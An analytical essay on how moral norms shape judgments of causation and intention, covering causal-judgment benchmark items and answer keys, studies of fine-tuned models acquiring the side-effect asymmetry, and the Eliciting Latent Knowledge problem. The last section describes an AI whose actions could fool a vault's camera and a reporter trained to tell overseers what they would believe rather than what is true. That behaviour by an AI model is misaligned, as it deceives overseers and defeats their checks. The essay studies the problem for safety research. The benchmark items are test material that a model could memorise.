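A single mechanism is attractive mainly because it would explain why so many judgments change in similar ways. Phillips and Knobe, in *The psychological representation of modality*, write that judgments about morality, probability and physical law often have exactly the same impact. They argue that people may represent these considerations separately but combine them when they think about what is possible. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, argue that people's automatic sense of what could happen leaves out some immoral options. If so, moral judgment could influence answers to any question that requires people to think about possibilities, even before they had any wish to blame someone.

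However, Phillips and colleagues do not claim that their explanation covers every case. They describe a study by Ames and Fiske in which people saw the same list of expenses resulting from a harm, and gave a higher total if the person responsible seemed more blameworthy. Adding up a list of costs doesn't involve imagining alternatives, and the inflated totals were plainly wrong. At least one other mechanism must therefore exist, and a desire to blame is a good candidate. If that desire can distort arithmetic, we have no reason to assume that it never affects judgments about cause or intention.

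Knowledge doesn't fit the theory easily either. Phillips and colleagues left it for future research, and the most natural extension seems to make the wrong prediction. Many philosophers think that knowing something requires being able to rule out the relevant ways it could be false. If harm makes people think of a harmless program as a relevant alternative, the chairman has one more possibility to rule out, so people should be less willing to say that he knew, but they are more willing. A defender could choose different alternatives, such as ones in which the chairman pays less attention, but would need a reason for choosing them that is independent of the results.

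Judgments about the true self are harder for every proposal to explain. If these judgments came from a desire to blame, we would expect people to say that a man who becomes cruel is showing who he really is. Instead, they see him as less true to himself than a man who becomes kind. Relevant alternatives explain little more. When a kind man becomes cruel, people may readily imagine him staying kind, but that doesn't explain why they would see kindness as part of his true self. If anything, a relevant alternative usually makes what actually happened seem more of a cause, so we might expect people to attribute the change for the worse more strongly to the man himself.

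A supporter could reply that "true self" is just people's name for the version of a person they find most natural to imagine. But that is an extra hypothesis, which doesn't follow from the theory. Kirfel and Phillips acknowledge a similar gap for happiness, where existing explanations appeal to the true self or to an evaluative element in the concept of happiness.

Belief in a good true self can't replace relevant alternatives as the general explanation, because some of the judgments to be explained are about wires and levers, which have no selves. The evidence fits a few mechanisms better than a single mechanism or a separate one for each word. Comparison with relevant alternatives probably contributes to judgments of cause, freedom, intention and doing or allowing, and blame may add to its effect in some cases. Judgments of happiness and the true self seem to depend on an ideal of how a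 person should live. It is still unclear which mechanism explains judgments of knowledge.

Even if a single mechanism explained every case, people could be right in some cases and wrong in others. It makes sense to consider what the captain ought to have done when deciding whether the storm forced him to act as he did, because "forced" is partly about which options were acceptable. But considering what the chairman ought to have done doesn't help us decide whether he knew what his program would do. That depends on what the vice-president told him and whether he believed it.

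## A benchmark whose answer key is what most people would say

AI developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The answers usually don't depend on anyone's opinion, as with the solution to an equation. But in one widely used set of questions about causes, the right answer is whatever most people would say. If people's values affect what they call a cause, the key reflects those values.

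The questions belong to BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 researchers, and to BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult ones. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) describes the causal judgement task as 187 items under the heading "How would a typical person answer each of the following questions about causation?" Each item is a story with a yes-or-no question. One is the story of the black and red wires. In another, a nurse carelessly gives the wrong drug to a man with incurable cancer, who has at most two months to live, and he dies within minutes. The question is whether her carelessness caused his premature death.

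Pawitan and Holmes gave the task to three models from 2024. GPT-4o matched the key on 67% of the questions, GPT-4 Turbo on 70% and Mistral Large 2 on 68%, while guessing would give 50%. When the researchers told the models to think again carefully, Mistral changed 87% of its answers and its score fell to 45%.

They also write that all their tasks involve "only logical inference or deductions", which is not true of this one. We can deduce that the machine would not have short-circuited without the black wire, but not how a typical person would describe the wire's part in it. Most people in *Causal Stories* said that the wire did not cause the short circuit.

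### Twenty-five votes per story

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 144 causal stories from 20 cognitive science papers, including the studies of the pens, the wires and the motion detector. The researchers had submitted an earlier version to BIG-Bench. They looked for pairs of stories in which a small change had significantly altered people's judgments, so norms probably matter more in this collection than in everyday questions about causes, such as why a car won't start.

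For each story, they collected yes-or-no answers from 25 people in the United States and Britain whose first language was English. They labelled a story Yes if more than 60% said yes, No if fewer than 40% did, and Ambiguous otherwise. This gave 48 Yes, 50 No and 46 Ambiguous stories.

With only 25 votes per story, chance can change the label. If the public were evenly divided about a story, a random sample of that size would still produce a Yes or No label about 23% of the time. If 65% of the public would say yes, the label would be Ambiguous about 37% of the time. The black wire got nine yes votes, and one more would have changed its label from No to Ambiguous. So even a model that predicted exactly how the public would divide on every story would not get a perfect score.

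By 2025, the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, so a team mostly from Google replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) uses 142 of MoCa's stories. The answer is Yes for 48 of them, No for 49 and Ambiguous for 45. The model must give the majority's answer, or reply "Ambiguous" if it expects people to split roughly evenly. In one story, Billy and Suzy set off a motion detector that needs only one person. Of the 25 people asked, 15 said that Billy caused it to go off, so the right answer is Ambiguous.

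### Alice, Zoe and the telephone

In another of these stories, a company lets only Alice log in to its central computer in the mornings and only Zoe in the afternoons, so that one of them is always free to answer the phone. Nobody knows that the computer deletes some spam e-mails containing dangerous viruses whenever two people use it at once. One day Zoe breaks the rule by logging in at 9 am, when Alice also logs in, and the e-mails are deleted. The question is whether Alice caused the e-mails to be deleted.

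Kazemi and colleagues use the story to illustrate a weakness of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. They write that people in such situations tend to say that Zoe caused the event and Alice did not. They say the model missed this because it applied "straightforward causal reasoning" and concluded that Alice was a cause. But their own table of examples lists "Yes" as the right answer for Alice, which is the answer the model gave.

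Either the key or the explanation must be wrong about this story. Kazemi and colleagues kept MoCa's majority answer for every story not labeled Ambiguous, so a Yes should mean that at least 16 of the 25 people called Alice a cause. They report the vote for Billy but not the vote for Alice, which Nie and colleagues' article doesn't give either. The individual votes in MoCa's public data would show whether the key or the explanation is wrong.

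Earlier research gives some support to the explanation. Kominsky and colleagues found causal supersession in a very similar story, though it seemed weaker when the deleted e-mails contained viruses, as they do here.

The form of the question could also matter. Nie and colleagues note that *The good, the bad, and the timely*, the study they took the story from, let people choose Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure". People could therefore single out Zoe. Someone asked only whether Alice caused the deletion can't say that Zoe was more of a cause, and may answer yes because the e-mails would have stayed if Alice had not logged in. In a related story in *Causal Stories*, nobody breaks a rule and the two log-ins send an empty e-mail. There, 68% said that Zoe, who logged in second, caused it. So people don't generally refuse to call someone a cause just because the outcome also depended on somebody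 else.

If most people did deny that Alice was a cause, their answer would be hard to defend. The rule is about answering the phone and has nothing to do with viruses. Hitchcock and Knobe justify singling out the rule-breaker on the grounds that this usually identifies what we should change, but here enforcing the rule would only have kept dangerous e-mails on the computer. A benchmark with No as the key would then penalise a model for ignoring a consideration it had good reason to ignore.

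### Questions with a value-free key

Kazemi and colleagues added 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes, whose answers don't depend on a vote. In one story, flowers die in hot weather unless someone waters them. The weather is hot, a neighbour doesn't water the flowers in her yard, and they die. Her inaction was necessary, because watering would have saved them, but not sufficient, because the hot weather was also needed to kill them. Both answers would stay the same if she had promised to water the flowers or if a drought order had forbidden it, though 25 people voting on whether she "caused" their death would probably vote differently in those cases.

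Value-free keys can contain mistakes too. Three experts in causal reasoning reviewed the questions, which came from an earlier dataset, and changed six of the answers, in some cases because they had rewritten the story. In one story, two people each order a third to shoot at a window. In the original key, the senior person's order was necessary, but the other order would have been enough, so the experts changed the answer to no. Anyone can check this correction by rereading the story, but checking a majority answer requires asking more people.

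In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 71% of the questions about necessary and sufficient causes, but only 45% of those about causal judgment. The table shows its results by type of question, with percentages calculated from the errors Kazemi and colleagues report.

| Type of question | Number | Errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgment, key Yes | 48 | 10 | 79% |
| Causal judgment, key No | 49 | 24 | 51% |
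| Causal judgment, key Ambiguous | 45 | 44 | 2% |
| Necessary cause | 30 | 6 | 80% |
| Sufficient cause | 28 | 11 | 61% |

The gap between 71% and 45% exaggerates the difference in difficulty. Guessing would give 50% on the questions about necessary and sufficient causes but only 33% on causal judgment, which has three possible answers. The Ambiguous stories also account for most of the gap. Without them, the model matched the majority on 63 of 97 stories, or 65%, not far below its score on the value-free questions. It was very bad at predicting when people would disagree, which is a different skill from identifying causes.

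The model's one correct "Ambiguous" was apparently for the story about Billy, and it was right for the wrong reason. Its explanation was that the detector would have gone off without Billy, so he could not definitively be called the cause. This explanation casts doubt on Billy's role but doesn't predict that people would split 15 to 10.

Kazemi and colleagues also tested other models, combining the two kinds of question into one score. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 54%, the same as GPT-4o, and no model scored above 54.5%. Yet on a task about counting objects, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o 6.5%. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that such reasoning models have made little progress on "softer" skills. Noise in the 25-person votes may also have lowered the scores, and the combined score could hide o3-mini doing better than GPT-4o on one kind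 of question and worse on the other. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so these results are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

### Similar scores with different habits

Nie and colleagues had used the same votes more cautiously. They calculated how often each model gave the majority's answer, as they would for accuracy, but called the result "agreement" to avoid implying that more is necessarily better. GPT-4 had the highest agreement on the causal stories, at 43%, with a margin of error of about six points. The researchers also warn that a high score on MoCa doesn't guarantee that a model shares human values.

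They then compared how much different features of the stories affected people's and models' answers. For each feature, they took the share of yes answers in stories that had it and subtracted the share in stories that didn't. People said yes about 25 percentage points more often when the event was abnormal than when it was normal. The difference was even larger for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, while several smaller models showed no such tendency.

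People were also more inclined to say yes in stories about prescriptive norms (what is forbidden) than in those about statistical norms (what is rare). GPT-4 had a similar tendency, but text-davinci-003 strongly favoured statistical norms, even though its overall agreement, 41%, was almost the same as GPT-4's. Two models can therefore have nearly the same score while responding mainly to different kinds of norm. The predecessor of text-davinci-003, text-davinci-002, leaned the same way as people, so later training on human feedback may have changed how the model treated norms, just as fine-tuning can change judgments of intention.

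These comparisons are less reliable than a vignette experiment because the stories with a feature often differ from those without it in many other ways. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of stories may have biased the estimates.

To check whether models disagreed with people because they had misread the stories, the researchers also asked four models to explain some of their mismatched answers. In ten causal stories, GPT-4 never misstated the facts, while text-curie-001, a much smaller model, misstated them in eight. In another test, text-davinci-002 read passages that people had selected from the stories and identified features such as a broken norm with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for always choosing the most common answer. Yet it agreed with the majority on only 38% of the stories, so a model can evidently recognise a broken rule without giving it the weight that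 people do.

### Causal understanding or a forecast of what people say

Kazemi and colleagues named their task "Causal Understanding". Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticises the habit of treating a benchmark score as if it were the ability in the benchmark's name. A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intend, and whether this task does is open to doubt.

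There is a good case for the name, because nobody could reliably predict these votes without understanding how the events depended on one another. A model that just looked for the rule-breaker would answer wrongly when one person is enough to set off the motion detector, because breaking the rule then makes Billy seem less of a cause. On the competence account, a speaker who ignores norms hasn't fully mastered the word "cause". Someone who asks why the receptionist ran out of pens probably wants to hear about the professor rather than everyone who took one.

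Some of Gemini's errors do look like failures of understanding. In one story, a student called Granger refuses to cheat in an exam that others cheat in, and narrowly beats a classmate to the last A. Most people said he did not cause her to miss the grades she needed for medical school. Gemini wrote that the other students' cheating had probably kept her from getting the higher grade, then answered that Granger was the cause.

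However, a model can also understand the events perfectly and still score badly. Kazemi and colleagues interpret Gemini's errors on the No stories as difficulty in recognising that there is no causal relationship, but a majority answer of no does not show that there is none. A model that calls the black wire a cause is marked wrong, even though the machine would not have short-circuited without it. A model could also score well with little understanding, because the stories come from published papers whose results may have been in its training data. Where people disagree about a norm, as they do about abortion, the answer key would depend on which side had more voters among the 25.

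The instructions ask what most people would say, which is a fact about people, so I would not call the key wrong. A model can correctly predict that most people would deny that the black wire caused the short circuit, even if its own answer is that the short circuit required both wires. But it would be a mistake to treat the score as a measure of how well a model understands causes. It would also be a mistake to train a model on the same key without the instructions, because the model would learn to state the majority's answer as a fact about the machine.

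Asking two questions about each story would test the two abilities separately. For Alice's story, the questions would be whether the e-mails would have stayed if she had not logged in, and whether most people would say that she caused them to disappear. BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains both kinds of question, but about different stories, so a wrong answer about Alice can't show whether a model misunderstood what happened on the computer or misjudged what most people would say.

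## Language models that acquired the intention asymmetry in fine-tuning

Someone who asks a chatbot whether an act was intentional usually wants to know about the act, not what most people would say about it. Yet chatbots tend to answer as most people do, calling bad side effects more intentional than good ones. One group of researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots and found almost no asymmetry before it.

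### Chat models and the chairman

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, collected 100 answers to Knobe's chairman story from each of four chat models. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional. Llama 2 Chat showed a smaller asymmetry. In Germany, about one person in ten gave the less common answer to each version. The first three models' answers therefore varied less than the public's, and their users would never have seen the minority view.

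The models rated blame or praise before they answered about intention. Claude 2.1's ratings differed much less between the two versions than people's did, but its answers about intention differed by the maximum possible. Llama 2 gave more blame and praise than people but had the smallest asymmetry in intention. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results make it less likely that such models derive their answers about intention from a judgment of blame.

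The chairman story is so well known that its results may appear many times in the models' training data, so the models might match people's answers to the original story but not to a reworded version. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports this pattern for 30 published scenarios. Four language models matched people's moral ratings of the originals, but rewording the scenarios changed people's ratings much more than the models'. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about the same.

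The order of the answer options can affect a model's answer more than the content of the question. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, asked GPT-3.5 how much praise the helpful chairman deserved, and 99% of its answers were "a lot of praise", the last option on the list. When they reversed the list, 96% of the answers were "no praise", now the last option. The answers about blame were more stable, with 94% still at the maximum after the reversal. GPT-3.5 also rated a director's encouragement of kissing as 0.58 standard deviations less intentional when the people kissing were gay men. Thousands of people who read the same stories for *Many Labs 2* had made no such distinction.

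### Ratings before and after fine-tuning

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. They usually use supervised tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and preference training, in which it learns to give the kind of answer people prefer. Some developers publish a model both before and after fine-tuning, so researchers can ask both versions the same questions.

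Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested three families of openly available models: Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They used 80 short stories from Ngo and colleagues' *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, 40 with a bad side effect and 40 with a good one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring at all what effect it has on them. The models had to answer the question "Did Bill intentionally cause the death of babies?" with a number from 0 to 10.

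A language model draws each piece of its answer at random from likely options, so its rating can change from one attempt to the next. Raimondi and colleagues collected 283 ratings of every story from each model, to match the number of people in Ngo and colleagues' study. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the draws are. They subtracted the average rating for good side effects from the average for bad ones. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

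| Model | Pretrained: bad | Pretrained: good | Gap | Fine-tuned: bad | Fine-tuned: good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
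| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap grew in all six models. Raimondi and colleagues cite a gap of 3.15 among people, whose ratings averaged 7.62 for the bad side effects and 4.47 for the good ones. But those ratings came from only 22 people, who read 20 of the 80 stories. Their source, *Intentionality attribution and emotion* (Zucchelli, Starita and colleagues, 2019), examined alexithymia, a difficulty in processing emotions, not the general public's answers. The tuned Llama and Mistral models have roughly half the human gap and Gemma-2-27B has nearly twice the human gap, so fine-tuning does not reliably produce an asymmetry of human size.

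Fine-tuning also raised the ratings of good side effects in every model except Gemma-2-27B. Four of the six tuned models rated good side effects above 5, the midpoint of the scale, so they tended to call both good and bad side effects intentional, but the bad ones more so. Only the smallest and largest Gemma models rated bad side effects above the midpoint and good ones below it, which is the pattern that made the chairman story famous.

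Raimondi and colleagues write that the effect grows with model size. That is true of the three Gemma models, but the Llama model with one billion parameters has a slightly larger gap than the one with eight billion.

The reported p-values are very small, which gives a misleading impression of certainty. Repeating the stories 283 times shows quite precisely how a model rates these 80 stories, just as asking one person the same question 283 times would show her opinion precisely. It tells us little about how the model would rate other stories. The better evidence for a general effect is that the gap grew in six models from three developers.

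### Whether the pretrained models were neutral

Raimondi and colleagues describe the pretrained models as unbiased. But a model could also have a small gap because it answers the question badly. A pretrained model has learned to continue documents, and many numbers could plausibly follow the word "Answer:". If it picked numbers at random, it would average 5 for both kinds of story and have no gap. The pretrained averages, between 3.5 and 5.6, are not very far from 5.

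The ratings are also hard to explain by a value-free concept of intention. If everything people knowingly bring about is intentional, ratings for both kinds of side effect should be near 10, since Bill knows what his gadget will do. If only what people aim at is intentional, both should be near 0. Someone who thinks intention comes in degrees could give a moderate rating, but a model with no settled answer would produce the same averages.

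Control stories would help to separate these possibilities. The researchers could have included one story in which a man kills someone on purpose and another in which a man kills someone by accident. A pretrained model that rated the first near 10 and the second near 0, but still rated good and bad side effects alike, would be distinguishing deliberate from accidental acts without showing the asymmetry. A model that gave all four stories a 5 would also show no asymmetry, but only because it was failing the task.

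Raimondi and colleagues find it noteworthy that the pretrained models hardly show the asymmetry, since the people who wrote the training text presumably have it. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model which words occur together without requiring consistent judgments, and that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries "that were present but suppressed". This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with calling the pretrained model unbiased or saying that fine-tuning introduced the asymmetry.

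*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) cites a finding by Reblitz-Richardson that models acquire a broad moral understanding in pretraining, and that later training adds a thin control which uses only part of that understanding to decide when to refuse a request. Refusing a request is not the same as judging an intention, but a pretrained model could similarly have learned how people use "intentionally" without being able to show it on a scale from 0 to 10.

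The asymmetry could therefore have appeared in the tuned models in at least three ways. The example answers may have contained it, people may have preferred answers that showed it, or fine-tuning may have taught the models to answer questions properly, which allowed a pattern from pretraining to appear. Raimondi and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of supervised tuning and preference training, but researchers could do so by testing a model after each stage. To test the third possibility, they could fine-tune a pretrained model only on factual questions with numerical answers and see whether the asymmetry still appears.

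### Replacing the tuned model's activations

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find where in the tuned models the asymmetry arises. These models consist of a stack of layers. Each layer receives a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text, adjusts them, and passes them to the next layer. The model derives its answer from the activations after the last layer.

They first compared the average activations for good and bad stories at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The averages hardly differed in the pretrained models but differed clearly in the middle and later layers of the tuned ones. This partly repeats the finding about the models' answers, because a tuned model that gives a higher number for bad stories than for good ones must have activations that differ somewhere at that point.

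Their main experiment is more informative. It uses layer patching, which works as follows:

1. The researchers run a story through the pretrained model and record the activations at every layer.
2. They choose one layer of the tuned model and replace its activations with those the pretrained model had at the same layer.
3. The remaining layers of the tuned model process the replaced activations and produce a rating.
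4. They do this for all 80 stories, calculate the gap, and start again with the next layer.

At the best layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning's effect is located in a few middle and late layers and that researchers can remove it without retraining.

The first of these conclusions is stronger than the method allows. Replacing the activations at layer 11 discards everything the tuned model has computed up to that point, so the patched model is the first eleven layers of the pretrained model followed by the remaining layers of the tuned one. If it has no gap, the tuned upper layers do not produce the asymmetry by themselves, but the changes that matter could be spread over all eleven lower layers. A patch at the last layer would leave almost nothing of the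 tuned model, so it should bring back roughly the pretrained model's small gap wherever the asymmetry came from. To test a single layer, the researchers would have to replace only what that layer adds and keep the tuned computation before it.

The size of the reduction is also suspicious. The pretrained models that supplied the activations had gaps of 0.24 for Llama, 0.06 for Mistral and 0.51 for Gemma, and the patched models had even smaller ones. This may be partly luck, because the results are noisy and the published figures are the lowest from any layer. It may also be that a tuned layer handles another model's activations poorly, so the patched model gives much the same rating whatever the story is about. The average ratings for good and bad stories after patching would help to distinguish these explanations, but Raimondi and colleagues report only the difference between the two averages.

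The researchers used four standard benchmarks to check whether patching damaged the models in other ways. For this test, they patched one of the most central layers with a small gap (layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma). Averaged over the benchmarks, the patched models scored between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points below the tuned ones, and the researchers describe the patch as "surgical". The changes were larger than these averages on two benchmarks, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

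| Model | Benchmark | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 63.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 45.1% | 54.1% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | 45.4% | 60.2% | 55.4% |

On MMLU, the patch moved all three models at least three quarters of the way back to their pretrained scores, which lowered the scores of Llama and Gemma but raised Mistral's. It also removed most of what Mistral had gained on TruthfulQA from fine-tuning. The patch evidently undoes much of fine-tuning besides the asymmetry, as we would expect if it discards the lower half or so of the tuned model. This is a questionable way to correct a supposed bias if the model then repeats more of people's misconceptions.

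### Larger and newer models

The before-and-after result covers only open models that are small by current standards. None of Raimondi and colleagues' six models is from 2026, and the largest has 27 billion parameters. That model had by far the largest gap, but they did not report patching it. No one appears to have published a test of 2026 models on matched good and bad side effects. Almeida and colleagues found that some larger models had the asymmetry in 2023, but they tested only fine-tuned chat models, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning produced it.

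The closest recent studies address other questions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) investigates how models represent intention, foreknowledge and control when they judge blame, and whether strengthening or weakening those representations changes the judgment. All its stories have bad outcomes, so it can't show what happens when the outcome is good.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) concerns patients whose illness may come from drinking, smoking, drugs or a bad diet. Models that reason at length before answering judged the patients' responsibility much as people did, but they and other models were much less willing than people to say that a patient was at fault. If newer models are generally reluctant to find fault, the blame account predicts that their judgments of intention should also show a smaller asymmetry. This would be easy to test.

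### Whether the models learned a bias

Raimondi and colleagues call the asymmetry a moral bias and treat its removal as an improvement. Almeida and colleagues note that researchers dispute that label even for people. On the competence account, the tuned models have learned something about the word "intentionally" that the pretrained ones couldn't express, and a patch that makes them rate good and bad side effects alike removes what they learned.

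The models' answers don't help to decide between the accounts, because a model can learn an answer without whatever produces it in people. Ngo and colleagues argue that people show the asymmetry because emotion leads them to call bad side effects intentional, while thinking about what is statistically normal leads them to deny that good ones are. Zucchelli and colleagues found a smaller asymmetry in people with alexithymia, who also reacted less emotionally to the bad side effects. This is evidence that emotion plays a role, though people with damage to a brain region important for emotion still show the asymmetry. Even if Ngo and colleagues are right, a model trained on the answers of people who react emotionally could give the same answers without reacting emotionally itself.

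The tuned models might also have learned to infer from Bill's indifference that he somewhat welcomed the deaths, as readers may infer about the chairman. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, cites an experiment that changed the story so that the harmful chairman welcomed the side effect less and the helpful chairman welcomed it more. People then judged the two acts equally intentional. Cova's figures show that a gap can remain when only the helpful chairman's attitude changes, so the inference may not fully explain the asymmetry.

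Raimondi and colleagues did not ask the models what Bill wanted, and they kept his indifference the same throughout. A simple test would be to add that he deeply regretted the deaths. People mostly deny that the woman who reluctantly fills in her pond makes the children sad intentionally. A model that had learned to consider an agent's attitude should therefore lower its rating for a regretful Bill, but one that had only learned to give high numbers to stories about dead babies would not.

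## What a reporter trained on human answers would inherit

A reporter's job, unlike that of the chatbots Raimondi and colleagues tested, would be to tell people what another AI model represents about the world, including things people can't observe. But its designers would have to train it on questions people can answer, and people's values affect some of those answers.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main part is a predictor, which uses the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video they like.

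Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond. The predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without representing the theft in some way. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a reporter whose answers reveal the theft.

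### Two reporters that agree on every question people can check

The obvious way to train the reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people understand everything that happens and can confidently answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers then hope the reporter will stay accurate when a stronger AI does things nobody understands.

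Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would pass this training. Suppose the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A direct translator finds the points where the predictor has placed the diamond and picks the matching option. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person would conclude. The two agree whenever the person would be right. If a thief has fooled the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

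Both reporters get a perfect score in training if the human answers are all correct, so the developers can't tell from the score which one they have. If people make any mistakes in those answers, the simulator scores higher because it copies the mistakes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of both points. In its model, the reporter earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the reporter can learn to predict, every reporter that performs optimally in all conditions will simulate the evaluator. Training can go wrong even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. For example, if an engineer correctly labels every program in a training set, a model trained on those labels could learn either to find bugs or to predict which bugs that engineer would find, and the difference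 would show only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer.

### How far the problem is limited to clear-cut questions

Christiano and colleagues avoid questions whose right answer is debatable. They want to test training methods by looking for cases in which the reporter is definitely wrong, so they ask whether the diamond is in the room rather than whether an AI is "lying" or what it is "trying" to do. They also set aside odd examples of ordinary concepts. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly committed a robbery, but it is less clear whether someone who replaces its atoms one by one over many years has done so. They call this restricted problem the "narrow" version and try to solve only that.

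Even the narrow version includes some questions about causes, because Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know why things look normal. If a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, perhaps nobody has touched it, or perhaps someone has replaced it with one chosen to look identical. The reporter has to distinguish these histories, but it can do so without moral judgment because they contain different events, and the chair is a replacement whether a thief or a friend brought it.

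Another example from Christiano and colleagues is closer to the problem of values. In it, people think that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, while an AI knows about viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say that miasma was not the reason. They would not count a failure here against a training method, because people's idea of miasma is too vague for a definite answer.

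The same approach is awkward for "cause". People say that Professor Smith caused the shortage of pens partly because he broke a rule by taking them. A translator that matched "cause" to whatever people respond to would therefore match it to something that includes rule-breaking.

### The argument that values carry over

The case for expecting a reporter to inherit people's values has three premises and a conclusion:

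1. Training rewards the reporter for matching people's answers.
2. Some of those answers vary with valence when the stated facts do not.
3. A reporter that matches them must therefore track valence.
4. So its answers to questions that nobody can check will vary with valence too.

In an appendix on errors in the data, Christiano and colleagues suggest a more forgiving score than an exact match with human answers. The developers generate an alternative to each of the reporter's answers, and the reporter loses a point only if a person finds its answer unambiguously worse than the alternative. This would probably weaken the effect of valence on answers about causes, since people often disagree about those. It would probably weaken the effect less for "intentionally", since most people call the chairman's harm intentional and many of them would presumably find the opposite answer clearly worse.

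There is good evidence that people's answers vary with valence, but the variation is not always large enough to matter. Most people say that the chairman knew what his program would do, whether it harmed or helped the environment, so a reporter limited to yes or no would answer yes in both cases. Readers of the experiments' stories also have to guess many facts that a predictor of a real vault or factory would represent.

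The reporter would not necessarily track valence. In real life, people who break rules are often careless or know more about the risk they are taking. A reporter could match nearly all the training answers by tracking carelessness and knowledge, unless the training included many cases that were alike in those respects. It might also learn a substitute for valence, such as whether someone broke a written rule. In the story about the racial identification law, this substitute would predict people's answers better than their opinion of the law would.

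A reporter that had learned such a substitute could behave strangely in new cases. It might name the rule-breaker as the cause in a factory where nobody takes the rules seriously, although people who knew the factory would answer differently. The conclusion is therefore a reasonable expectation but not certain. It is most secure if the reporter is one of the two that Christiano and colleagues describe, because a human simulator would copy the effect of valence and a direct translator might too.

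### Two valves and a burst tank

In an invented example, a factory has a tank with two inlet valves. The tank can take the flow from either valve alone, but it bursts if both are open. On Monday, the rules allow Petra to open her valve and forbid Karl to open his. Both open their valves at nine o'clock that day to fill the tank, and it bursts. Neither knew that the other was opening a valve or that the tank could burst.

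The table compares this story with one that is identical except that the rules allow Karl and forbid Petra. The answers in the first five rows follow from the story. The last row is a guess based on the experiments on causal supersession.

| Question | Rules forbid Karl | Rules forbid Petra |
|---|---|---|
| Would the tank have burst if Petra had left her valve shut? | No | No |
| Would Petra's valve have burst the tank by itself? | No | No |
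| Did Petra foresee that the tank would burst? | No | No |
| Did Petra want it to burst? | No | No |
| Did Petra break a rule? | No | Yes |
| Did Petra cause the tank to burst? | Probably no | Probably yes |

Only the answers about the rule and the cause change. The burst depended on Petra's valve as much as on Karl's, but an engineer who asks whether Petra caused it, and hears that she did not, could easily conclude that her valve had nothing to do with it. The engineer needs to know that the burst depended on both valves to fit a device that stops them from opening at once.

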